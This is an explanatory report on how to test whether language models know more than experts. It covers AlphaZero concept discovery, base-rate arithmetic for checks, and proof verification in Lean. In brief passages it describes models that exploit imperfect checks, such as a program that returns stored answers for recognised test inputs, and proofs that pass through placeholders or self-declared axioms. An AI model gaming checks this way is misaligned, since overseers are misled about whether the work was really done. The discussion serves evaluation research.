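# Checking whether language models know more than experts: proof, code, forecasts and experiments

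## Background: how superhuman concepts were found in a chess program

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, superhuman knowledge means knowledge, or a way of reasoning, that a machine has and no human expert has. Chess programs have outplayed the best people since the late 1990s. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now work on problems in mathematics, programming and science, which raises the question of whether they know things that no expert does. If a model's answer goes beyond what any expert knows, experts cannot judge whether it is a discovery or a mistake, so researchers need a test that does not depend on expert opinion.

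The most complete worked example comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted new chess concepts from the internal workings of the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, had described the method in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

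### Activations and concepts

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, the model's activations. A list of *d* numbers is also a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space of *d* dimensions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the last step of the computation as

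P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x)ᵀ unemb(y)).

Here emb(x) is the activation vector for the text x, say "He is the", and unemb(y) is a stored vector for a candidate next token y, say "king". Their dot product is a number that is larger when the two vectors line up. The softmax function turns the numbers for all the candidate tokens into probabilities that add up to one.

Concepts like "royalty" or "female" aren't labelled in such a network, so researchers often look for them as directions in the space of activations. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where adding roughly the same vector takes you from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". If a concept is a direction *v*, you measure how much of it is present by multiplying the activations by *v*. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives the condition that the result should rise with the presence of the property. You can also change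 the model's output by pushing the activations along the direction. When researchers at Anthropic raised the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, its output focused more on the bridge.

This is a working assumption, and it sometimes fails. Language models seem to place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. In one of their examples, researchers trained linear probes, simple readers that look for one direction, on a network that had learned the board game Othello from game records. Probes for "black disc or white disc" were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my disc or your disc" reached 99%. The network did represent the board, but in terms the researchers had not first thought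 to look for.

### Knowledge on one side only

Schut and colleagues write M for everything a machine knows, including the abilities this knowledge gives it, and H for what humans know, defined the same way. In chess, both sets include the fact that a queen is worth more than a bishop. Only H includes how to exploit a tired opponent who is short of time, because AlphaZero trained to find the best move, not to beat a particular person. M−H is what the machine has and people lack. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

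Most research in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, is about concepts in the overlap, because researchers already have names for them. The overlap is large even for AlphaZero, which never saw a human game. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, recovered many human chess concepts from its activations. Hewitt, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, apply the same two sets to language models and suspect that even concepts that seem to match would differ on close inspection. Concepts in M−H have no labels to search with, so researchers have to find them without knowing in advance what they are.

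### From a search tree to a concept vector

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of how the game will end (the value). A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, then explores a tree of possible continuations, returning most often to the ones that look good. A rollout is one path through this tree, a sequence of future moves and the resulting positions. For each position, the search produces a chosen rollout and several worse ones, which either have lower value estimates or were visited less often.

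The method compares the activations along the two kinds of path. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations at step *t* of the chosen rollout and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of a worse one. The program then solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T,

where *T* is the depth of the rollout and ‖v‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries of *v*. Keeping that sum small drives most entries to zero. This suits the authors' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge: useful for a task, and stripped of whatever is irrelevant. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and they read (3, 1, 4) on the good path and (1, 1, 6) on the bad one. A vector that picks out the first number and ignores the others gives 3 against 1 and passes. (Taken literally, a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality too, so a working solver must also demand some positive gap.)

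A plan may be good because it brings something about, such as more active pieces, or because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. For prevention, the inequality is reversed. Sometimes the program chooses more or less arbitrarily between two equally good lines, so there is no concept to find. The method therefore drops pairs whose statistics are close. Schut and colleagues give the cut-offs in the preprint as a value gap of 0.20 and 10% of visits. The method also adds worse rollouts that branch off one or more moves later. Each added rollout provides more inequalities, which makes a vector less likely to fit by accident or mix several ideas.

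The team made two choices to focus the search on ideas that people may lack. First, they took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, reasoning that the program had learned whatever separates the two versions late in training. Under the standard formula for Elo, the chess rating system, a 75-point gap means that the stronger side should score about 61% of the points. Second, they looked for layers where the network's activations span more independent directions for AlphaZero's games than for grandmasters' games. They counted 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games at layer 19, and 6,771 and 6,544 at layer 23. The raw board inputs showed no such gap (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters), so greater variety on the board does not explain it.

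The differences are about 5% and 3%. They are only weak evidence that M−H is not empty, because grandmasters may know a concept even if its direction is missing from a sample of their games.

### The two filters

Many of the resulting vectors are useless because they fit only a single position or encode something every club player knows. The first filter keeps a vector only if another network can learn from it. For each vector *v*, the team collected positions whose chosen and worse rollouts satisfy the inequalities, and called these the concept's prototypes. They then picked a student network from the snapshots of AlphaZero taken during its training, choosing the latest one that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the finished program on some prototypes and tested it on others it had not seen. With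 this choice of student, the filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

For the remaining concepts, fifty passes over a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play to reach. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The students trained on prototypes did better even on the random positions, so part of what they learned was probably better chess in general.

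The second filter tests for novelty. It approximates each vector using the main directions in AlphaZero's games, then using the same number of main directions in human games. A vector passes only if the approximation from AlphaZero's games has the smaller error no matter how many directions are used. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Out of a thousand candidates, about 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

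### Four grandmasters

The last step tested whether people could learn the concepts. The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they solved the puzzles unaided. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but no verbal explanation or label for the concept. In the third, they solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. Puzzles were assigned at random to the first or third phase.

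| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster played the bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's position matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six on the usual scale, and continues developing. The sacrifice leaves White better because the pawn is on h6, and White would otherwise be lost. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but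 the grandmasters found the combination unnatural. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four after.

Schut and colleagues claim only a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But their own counts show a net gain of eleven puzzles over thirteen concepts, with scores rising on eight concepts and falling on two, which implies a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero. Some improvement probably occurred, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

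It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned, because their training had no comparison like the curriculum of random AlphaZero positions used for the student networks. A grandmaster who learned only to look for slow, strange moves would also have scored higher the second time. The authors raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway, which is fair but does not replace a control group. Most important for this report, a puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster's move matched AlphaZero's. A different move of equal strength scored nothing, and if AlphaZero was wrong about a position, learning its error counted as progress.

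### Relevance and ground truth

The work draws on chess for two things that are easy to run together.

AlphaZero's search tree provides a relevance signal, which shows researchers which internal differences matter. Layer 19 of AlphaZero has 16,384 numbers, and many of them differ between any two positions, mostly for reasons unrelated to winning. The search tree supplies matched pairs of lines that begin from the same position with the same player to move, one preferred and the other rejected. Any consistent difference between the two sets of activations is a candidate for the reason one line was preferred.

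But the preference comes from AlphaZero's value estimates, which come from the same network that the method is meant to explain. Schut and colleagues call these estimates noisy in the preprint, and the only check on them is the program's self-play. Suppose that the network overrated some pawn structure. The search would favour lines that lead to it, and the optimisation would return a sparse vector. The vector would pass the teachability filter, because a student network could learn to copy the habit, and the novelty filter, because human games would not contain it. Neither filter can distinguish a superhuman idea from a mistake that humans don't make.

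Ground truth rules out the blunder, as far as anything can. It is a fact that settles whether a claim is right, independent of the model's opinion or a judge's. In chess, the rules determine whether a game is a win, a loss or a draw, whatever anyone thought of the moves. Elo ratings combine these results on one scale for people and programs. The results show beyond serious dispute that AlphaZero plays better than any human.

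Game results show that AlphaZero plays better than grandmasters overall. When the two disagree over a move, AlphaZero is therefore more likely to be right, but no game result has tested that particular move. Databases called tablebases give the outcome under perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left, but the team removed those positions from its material. A more direct test would be to play each puzzle out many times from both moves against an independent engine. For now, the soundness of any single concept is inferred from the strength of the program that contains it.

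A general language model has neither a built-in search tree nor ready-made value estimates. It produces text one token at a time. A researcher can draw a hundred different answers to the same question, but they come without estimates of which is best. Token probabilities are no substitute, since they measure how likely a text is as a continuation, and a popular error can be very likely. Schut and colleagues suggest that their framework could extend to other systems, but they did not try it on any.

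Most of what a language model produces also has no final score. No rule determines which of two accounts of why a war began is right, or which of two pieces of advice on running a company is better. Public leaderboards give chatbots Elo-style ratings, but these are based on people's votes for one answer over another. They measure what people prefer, so they are least useful where a model might know better than the voters.

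The lack of a score matters more for language models than it would have for AlphaZero, because it is less clear at the outset that M−H contains anything. AlphaZero started from the rules and trained on results, whereas language models start from human writing. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) argues that they inherit human representations from that writing, and treats it as an open question whether they can form new abstractions or only recombine old ones. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the superhuman insights of game-playing systems to training that rewards high returns even when a strategy has no human precedent. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, hope that people can learn superhuman concepts from language models by conversing with them. A conversation can convey an idea, but showing that the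 idea is right requires an answer from outside the conversation. Only some of a model's output can be checked against such an answer: proofs, programs, dated forecasts and predictions about experiments.

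## What has to be shown before a model's knowledge counts as beyond experts

Suppose a model's answer passes a check, such as a proof checker accepting its proof or an experiment turning out as the model predicted. The conclusion that the model knows something no expert knows still depends on four premises.

1. Truth: the claim is true.
2. Novelty: no expert had it, or would readily have reached it.
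3. Origin: it came from what the model has learned, not from luck or sheer search.
4. Reuse: what researchers have identified is a concept that works on new cases, not one answer.

A pass is evidence of truth. It is usually weak evidence for the other three, or none at all.

### Truth

Suppose a hospital asks a model for a program that calculates drug doses from body weight. The program passes all thirty of the hospital's tests, but none of them involves a premature baby, and it returns ten times the right dose for anyone under two kilograms. The claim that it calculates doses correctly is false even though it passed every test.

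Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often incorrect programs pass the tests on two standard sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They took programs that had passed the original tests and ran them on much larger hidden test suites. Programs from weaker models failed the larger suites more often than programs from stronger ones, so the rate of false passes depends on the model as well as the tests. Tasks that needed more attempts also tended to produce more false passes, because they were harder. At the edge of expert knowledge, even the best model probably gets most problems wrong, so the false-pass rate measured on routine tasks is likely to be lower than the rate on these problems.

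Tests and experiments don't establish that a claim is true. Even the larger test suites may have gaps, and Stroebl and colleagues simply assume that a program which passes the full suite is correct. This is much less of a worry for formal proofs, where they treat the proof checker as an oracle, a check that never accepts a wrong answer. Elsewhere, reliability is a matter of degree, so it is useful to know how often a check accepts false claims.

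### Novelty

A claim can be true and unknown to the leading specialists without being beyond experts, because another expert may already have published it. Suppose a model suggests that a gout drug slows a rare eye disease and a clinical trial confirms it, but the same result then turns up in a Hungarian thesis from 1987.

The premise also rules out whatever experts would readily have reached, even if it is absent from the record. For example, a model asked for the sum of the digits of 7 to the power 5,000 may give a number that nobody has ever written down, but any student with a laptop could find it in a second.

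Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) use a looser standard in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, where they define a discovery as a true statement that is absent from the training data. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. An output counted as a discovery if it exactly matched an entry in a test set that postdates the model's knowledge cutoff. These matches are good evidence that a model can go beyond its data. However, they provide no evidence about M−H, the set of things that machines know and people don't, because the entries were already in a dataset before the models proposed them.

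The hardest objection to the novelty premise is that nobody can observe which ideas experts would have reached. Good ideas often look obvious afterwards, and a critic can always say that someone would soon have had them. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether researchers could plausibly have proposed an idea. They identified 273 recurring ideas in 16,068 papers about language models. One program learned which ideas fit together in a single paper. Another learned from the publications of 39,791 authors which ideas tend to appear in the same person's work, and used this to estimate whether any group of researchers could plausibly have proposed a given combination.

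The team used only data from before 2025 to select less than 1% of the possible combinations, and recovered those that appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate of chance. For strictly novel combinations, the rate fell to 3.24 times chance, even when the ranking favoured ideas that no group seemed placed to propose. Much of what a field publishes in one year can apparently be anticipated from its earlier papers, so an idea may be missing from the literature only because nobody has written it up yet.

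Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is limited because researchers can think of more than they publish and the data cover only one research community. Solving a problem that experts are known to have worked on without success is better evidence of novelty.

### Origin

A program can open a safe by trying all 10,000 four-digit codes, without any information about which one is right. Language models can succeed in a similar way, because a researcher can draw as many answers as the budget allows and keep whichever one passes a check. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), researchers drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. For many of the problems, correct answers appeared but were rare. If a check then picks out a correct answer, the success is partly due to the check.

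A model that finds an answer only after many attempts may still know something about it. If the answer is a twenty-digit number, a blind guess would succeed once in 10²⁰ tries. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has narrowed the possibilities by a factor of 10¹⁶, as if it had supplied sixteen of the digits and left the last four to search. Because search and learning can both contribute to a result, a report of it should give the number of attempts. Repeating the run and trying related problems helps to rule out luck.

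Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't yet have. They count the second and third as superhuman knowledge. Early chess engines are the standard example of the first, since they relied on human chess knowledge and beat people by examining far more variations.

At least one other source of better performance is easy to mistake for knowledge. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess, excluding games by players above a certain rating. The models learned only to predict the next symbol in the record. A model trained on players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500, as did one trained on players rated up to 1300.

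The explanation is a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. Suppose that, of a hundred weak players in the same position, forty would find the best move and the other sixty would split evenly among six different blunders. A model that has learned these frequencies and samples from them (temperature 1) plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always plays the most popular move, which is the best one. This has the same effect as a vote among the players, in which the errors cancel out because they are spread over different moves.

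Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a model that samples moves in proportion to their frequency in its data can't beat the best player in that data. Lowering the sampling temperature makes it possible to beat that player. In the experiments, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions.

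However, the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The moves in its data were less varied. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. Voting can't remove errors that most of the voters share. The researchers also say the result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not.

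A model can outscore every individual expert using only human knowledge, if it applies that knowledge more consistently than they do. To rule out this explanation, researchers need to compare the model with a group of many experts, either by pooling their answers or by letting them confer. If the group matches the model, the model's advantage over individuals shows only that it combines expert judgements well.

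### Does recombining human knowledge count?

Averaging experts' answers is the least creative way for a model to outdo its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two others. A model can select which experts to follow, answering legal questions as lawyers do and questions about codes as cryptographers do. It can also generalise by combining facts from different experts into an answer that none of them could have given.

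One experiment tested whether a model could combine facts from different experts. It used an invented world of fictional people and places, so the model could not have seen the facts before. Each simulated expert knew one cluster of facts. For example, using names made up for this report, one expert might know that Ana was born in Velm, and another that the mayor of Velm is Tor. The model read what all the experts wrote and then had to answer questions like "Who is the mayor of Ana's birthplace?" On questions that no single expert could answer, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that exploits simple patterns, such as which names most often go with a relation.

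Accuracy rose above 60% when the model could write out the intermediate step. But Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because the model now looks up one expert's fact and then another's. They also say their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery", where a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had.

On a literal reading, the name of the mayor is new knowledge and belongs to M−H, because no expert had it. Schut and colleagues' definition is also broad enough to include new connections between existing concepts. There is a long tradition of treating such connections as creative. Artiles and colleagues recount that the writer Arthur Koestler described creativity as joining previously unconnected frames of thought, and that Margaret Boden, who studied creativity and computing, wrote of "combinational" creativity. If combining old ideas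 didn't count as new knowledge, a good deal of human science wouldn't count either.

The argument against counting such an answer as beyond experts is that the two experts could have produced it in a minute's conversation. A deeper objection is that combining old ideas falls short of forming a new abstraction. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* cites a test by Zeng and colleagues (2026), in which the language model GPT-2, trained on text, failed to arrive at the idea of zero, though it learned the idea quickly from a few examples. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about what today's models can do.

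Some evidence suggests that models also recombine ideas in a narrow range of ways. Artiles and colleagues argue that language models, when asked for new research ideas, return to fashionable concepts and familiar combinations. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a much larger study that invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that models had derived from their papers. Older-style models, which answer without reasoning first, produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists, so it is risky to rely on one model to judge another's recombinations.

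A model may behave timidly and learn from human text, but neither fact proves that its knowledge is limited to what experts know. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about AI risk, points out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A doctor can copy a patient's ammonia level from the lab result, but a model predicting the next word of the record has to infer the level from the patient's symptoms. Training rewards any internal patterns that help it do this, including ones no doctor has noticed.

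The same page describes an objection that AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, may have won only by applying human skill more consistently. DeepMind answered this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself and surpassed the top human players in three days. Nobody has an equivalent answer for language models. If Anyone Builds It argues that human text doesn't fundamentally limit what language models can learn, but concedes that this doesn't show they will make discoveries.

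On balance, recombination should count when it meets the novelty premise for experts working together, not only for each expert alone. A combination of ideas that specialists had every chance to try but did not find passes this test, while the mayor's name does not. Such a success supports the claim that the model found a new connection, but further evidence is needed to show that it formed a new abstraction.

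### Reuse

A model designs a shelf bracket that is 8% lighter than any engineer's and holds the same load. The manufacturer then asks for brackets for three other loads, and the model's designs are no better than the engineers'. The first bracket is a real improvement, but it doesn't seem to follow from any principle of bracket design that engineers could learn.

Many searches by AI systems are for this kind of result. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei discusses AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. Wei says such work can be seen as "overfitting" to a single problem. That would be a fault in ordinary machine learning, where the aim is to do well on unseen cases, but a solution to one important unsolved problem may be all that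 anyone wants.

A true answer to an open question is knowledge even if it leads to no further results, so it is fair to object to requiring reuse at all. But such an answer isn't a concept in Schut and colleagues' sense. Their example of a concept is a beak, which people can use to identify birds once they learn what it is. Interpretability researchers need reusable concepts like this, because a direction in a network's activations that fits only one answer may encode nothing more than that answer.

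Evidence for reuse has to come from new cases. A model that beats engineers on one load should beat them on others, and people who study its designs should improve on loads they haven't seen. Even this test will be hard to apply to the most interesting material. Kim and colleagues note that knowledge may exceed the learner's capacity, which makes it difficult to validate directly. If nobody learns the concept, that might mean there was no concept, or that it was too hard for the students.

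### How to compare one check with another

Mathematics, programming, forecasting and laboratory science offer very different checks. Eight measures make it possible to compare them.

| Measure | What it describes | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | How rarely the check accepts a false claim | A faulty program passes tests that have gaps |
| Coverage | The share of the domain's important claims that the check can judge at all | A proof checker cannot judge which theorems are worth proving |
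| Faithfulness | Whether the statement under test means what people intended | A formal theorem leaves out the difficult case |
| Noise | How far chance affects the verdict | One dry day says little about a forecast of 70% rain |
| Delay | The time between the claim and the verdict | A claim about diet and lifespan takes decades to test |
| Cost | The money, equipment and labour that each verdict needs | Every candidate drug needs its own laboratory work |
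| Resistance to gaming | How well the check holds up when a model trains or searches against it | A program recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers |
| Unit certified | What a pass supports: one claim, an average score or a concept | A high average leaves each single answer uncertain |

A proof checker may correctly confirm that a proof is sound, meaning that every step follows, even though the theorem it checked is not faithful to what the mathematician meant. It matters just as much whether a claim is about a single answer or about general ability. A record of good forecasts supports a claim about a forecaster's judgement in general, but any one of the forecasts may have been lucky.

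Wei gives a partly overlapping list of properties: agreement on what a good solution is, speed, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a score that ranks solutions by quality. He uses the list for a different purpose, to argue that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how easily its solutions can be verified. But a check that is quick and easy to run also gives a model many chances to exploit the check's weaknesses. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect checks may learn to do this instead of solving the task.

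### Why a pass can still be a long shot

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 20 are true and beyond what experts know, and the other 980 are false. A check accepts 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. It would then accept 16 true claims and 49 false ones, so only about 25% of the accepted claims would be true.

Now suppose that the check accepts just 0.01% of false claims. The expected number of false passes falls to about 0.1, and more than 99% of the passes are real. The model and its claims are the same in both cases. In general,

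share of passes that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of claims that are true, *s* is the share of true claims that the check accepts, and *f* is the share of false claims that it accepts. When *p* is small, *f* has to be much smaller still.

The argument is familiar from medical testing, where most positive results for a rare disease can be false alarms. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applied it to science, arguing that the probability of a finding being true depends on the ratio of true to false relationships that a field tests and on the size and bias of its studies. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics have called Ioannidis's assumptions too pessimistic. A more generous estimate of *p* would raise the share of real findings without changing the formula.

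There are reasons to expect a low *p* for claims beyond expert knowledge. Uzunoglu and colleagues place discoveries on a frontier between statements that the training data already settle and statements that look no better than random falsehoods. If a model's statements on this frontier are true with average probability *γ*, it will make *γ*/(1 − *γ*) discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood at *γ* = 0.5, but only one per 49 falsehoods at *γ* = 0.02, as in the example. A model can improve the ratio by keeping to safer statements, but those are closer to what its data already settle.

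Repeated attempts make matters worse. If the model submits twenty different arguments for each claim, and the weaker check errs independently each time, a false claim has a 64% chance of passing at least once. About 629 false claims then pass alongside the 20 true ones, so only 3% of the claims that pass are true. Stroebl and colleagues found a milder form of this in their programming tasks. Once they assigned a penalty to false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

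The example also assumes that every true claim is new to experts. If 200 of the 980 false claims were instead truths that experts already know, the stricter check, with one attempt, would accept 160 of them along with the 16 that are new to experts. Only about 9% of the accepted claims would then be what the researchers are looking for. Making the check perfectly sound would leave that figure at 9%, because soundness only keeps out false claims.

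## Mathematics: what explicit examples, machine-checked proofs and refereed proofs each certify

Mathematicians check claims in three main ways. Some claims come down to a calculation that anyone can repeat, and some proofs can be checked step by step by a computer program. Most often, other mathematicians read a proof written in prose and decide whether they believe it. These checks rely on human judgement to very different degrees. In 2026, AI systems produced notable results that were checked in each of these ways.

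### An example anyone can compute

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, was that a map made of polynomials must have a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). The map's Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from its derivatives and measures how much it stretches areas near a point, is 1 everywhere.

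In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. He had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The mathematician Terence Tao writes the map out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

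F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The first thing to check is that the Jacobian determinant is constant. At the origin, only the terms z, y and 2x contribute to it, and they give −2. Computer algebra quickly shows that everything else cancels, so the determinant is −2 everywhere. The second thing to check is that the map has no inverse, and it's enough to find two different points that it sends to the same point.

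| Point (x, y, z) | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

All three points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the starting point can't be recovered from the result, and the conjecture is false.

Readers can run the check without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or the model. *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code for it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the day after Alpöge's post, repeats it in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A wrong map has practically no chance of passing, so it doesn't matter how many wrong maps the model may have tried first.

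The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has held up. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, accepts it in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) and shows how someone could have found one with elementary mathematics. Gao constructs others in every dimension above two in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026, last revised in November). The conjecture is true in one dimension and still open in two.

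An example can prove that something exists or refute a claim that something always holds, but it can't prove such a claim. If the Jacobian conjecture had been true, no number of maps that satisfied it would have proved it.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A user or a language model writes a statement and its proof in Lean. Helper programs called tactics fill in routine steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. Mistakes by the tactics or the language model don't get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

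Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ k, b = 2 * k) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem. They take two natural numbers, *a* and *b*, and assume that there is some *k* with *a* = 2*k* (∃ means "there is") and likewise for *b*. The conclusion is that *a* + *b* is also twice some number. The last three lines prove it. They name the two halves *m* and *n* and give *m* + *n* as half of the sum, and a tactic called omega does the arithmetic.

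A file can pass through Lean without containing a complete proof. "Sorry" is a placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning so that people can work on a long project in pieces. An author can also declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and that axiom can be the theorem itself. Both are easy to detect, because one command lists every axiom a proof depends on.

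*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, sets out what would count as a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The proof must not contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and may use only Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third allows equivalent objects to be treated as one.

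### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose that someone translating the theorem about even numbers confuses "there is" (∃) with "for every" (∀).

```
theorem even_add_even_wrong (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∀ k, b = 2 * k) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  have h0 := ha 0
  have h1 := ha 1
  exfalso
  omega
```

The assumption is now that *a* equals twice every number at once, so it would have to equal both 0 and 2, which is impossible. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, and the same proof would show that *a* + *b* is odd. Lean accepts the theorem because the logic is valid, but the theorem doesn't apply to any numbers.

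Real mistakes are harder to see. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example, which defines a number as the smallest *n* for which *x₁* + *x₂* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. No such *n* exists, because *x₁* = *n* and *x₂* = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so the file compiles and the number is set to 0 without warning.

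*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is meant to state famous problems correctly, but reviewers found serious errors in it in September 2026. In its version of the Hodge conjecture, the geometric objects had no points, so the conjecture was vacuously true, like the theorem above. Its version of P versus NP put every problem in the class NP, which would have made it easy to prove that P and NP differ, since no program can solve some problems. A two-dimensional toy model was enough to satisfy the statement about Yang–Mills theory, which comes from particle physics.

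The collection also had trouble with the Navier–Stokes problem, which can be solved by proving any one of four statements. A natural translation, that at least one of the four is true, can be proved without any fluid dynamics. Roughly, one statement is that smooth flows never break down and another is that some do, so one of them must be true. The maintainers removed this version twice.

A person who writes all the definitions can prove a theorem that sounds impressive but establishes little. In *New Member*, a post on a Lean forum, Washburn (2025) announced a 9,250-line proof of the Yang–Mills problem with no extra axioms and no "sorry". The proof rested on his own framework, Recognition Science. The code may well be valid, but it bears on the prize problem only if terms such as "gauge field" mean the same thing there as they do in physics.

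Lean checks the proof, but a person still has to read the statement and every definition it uses. That is three lines for the theorem on even numbers and may be thousands for a theorem about quantum fields.

### Proofs judged by readers

Most mathematics has never been checked with a proof assistant. Other mathematicians read the proofs, referees report on them to journals, and confidence in a result grows as more people use it without finding a problem.

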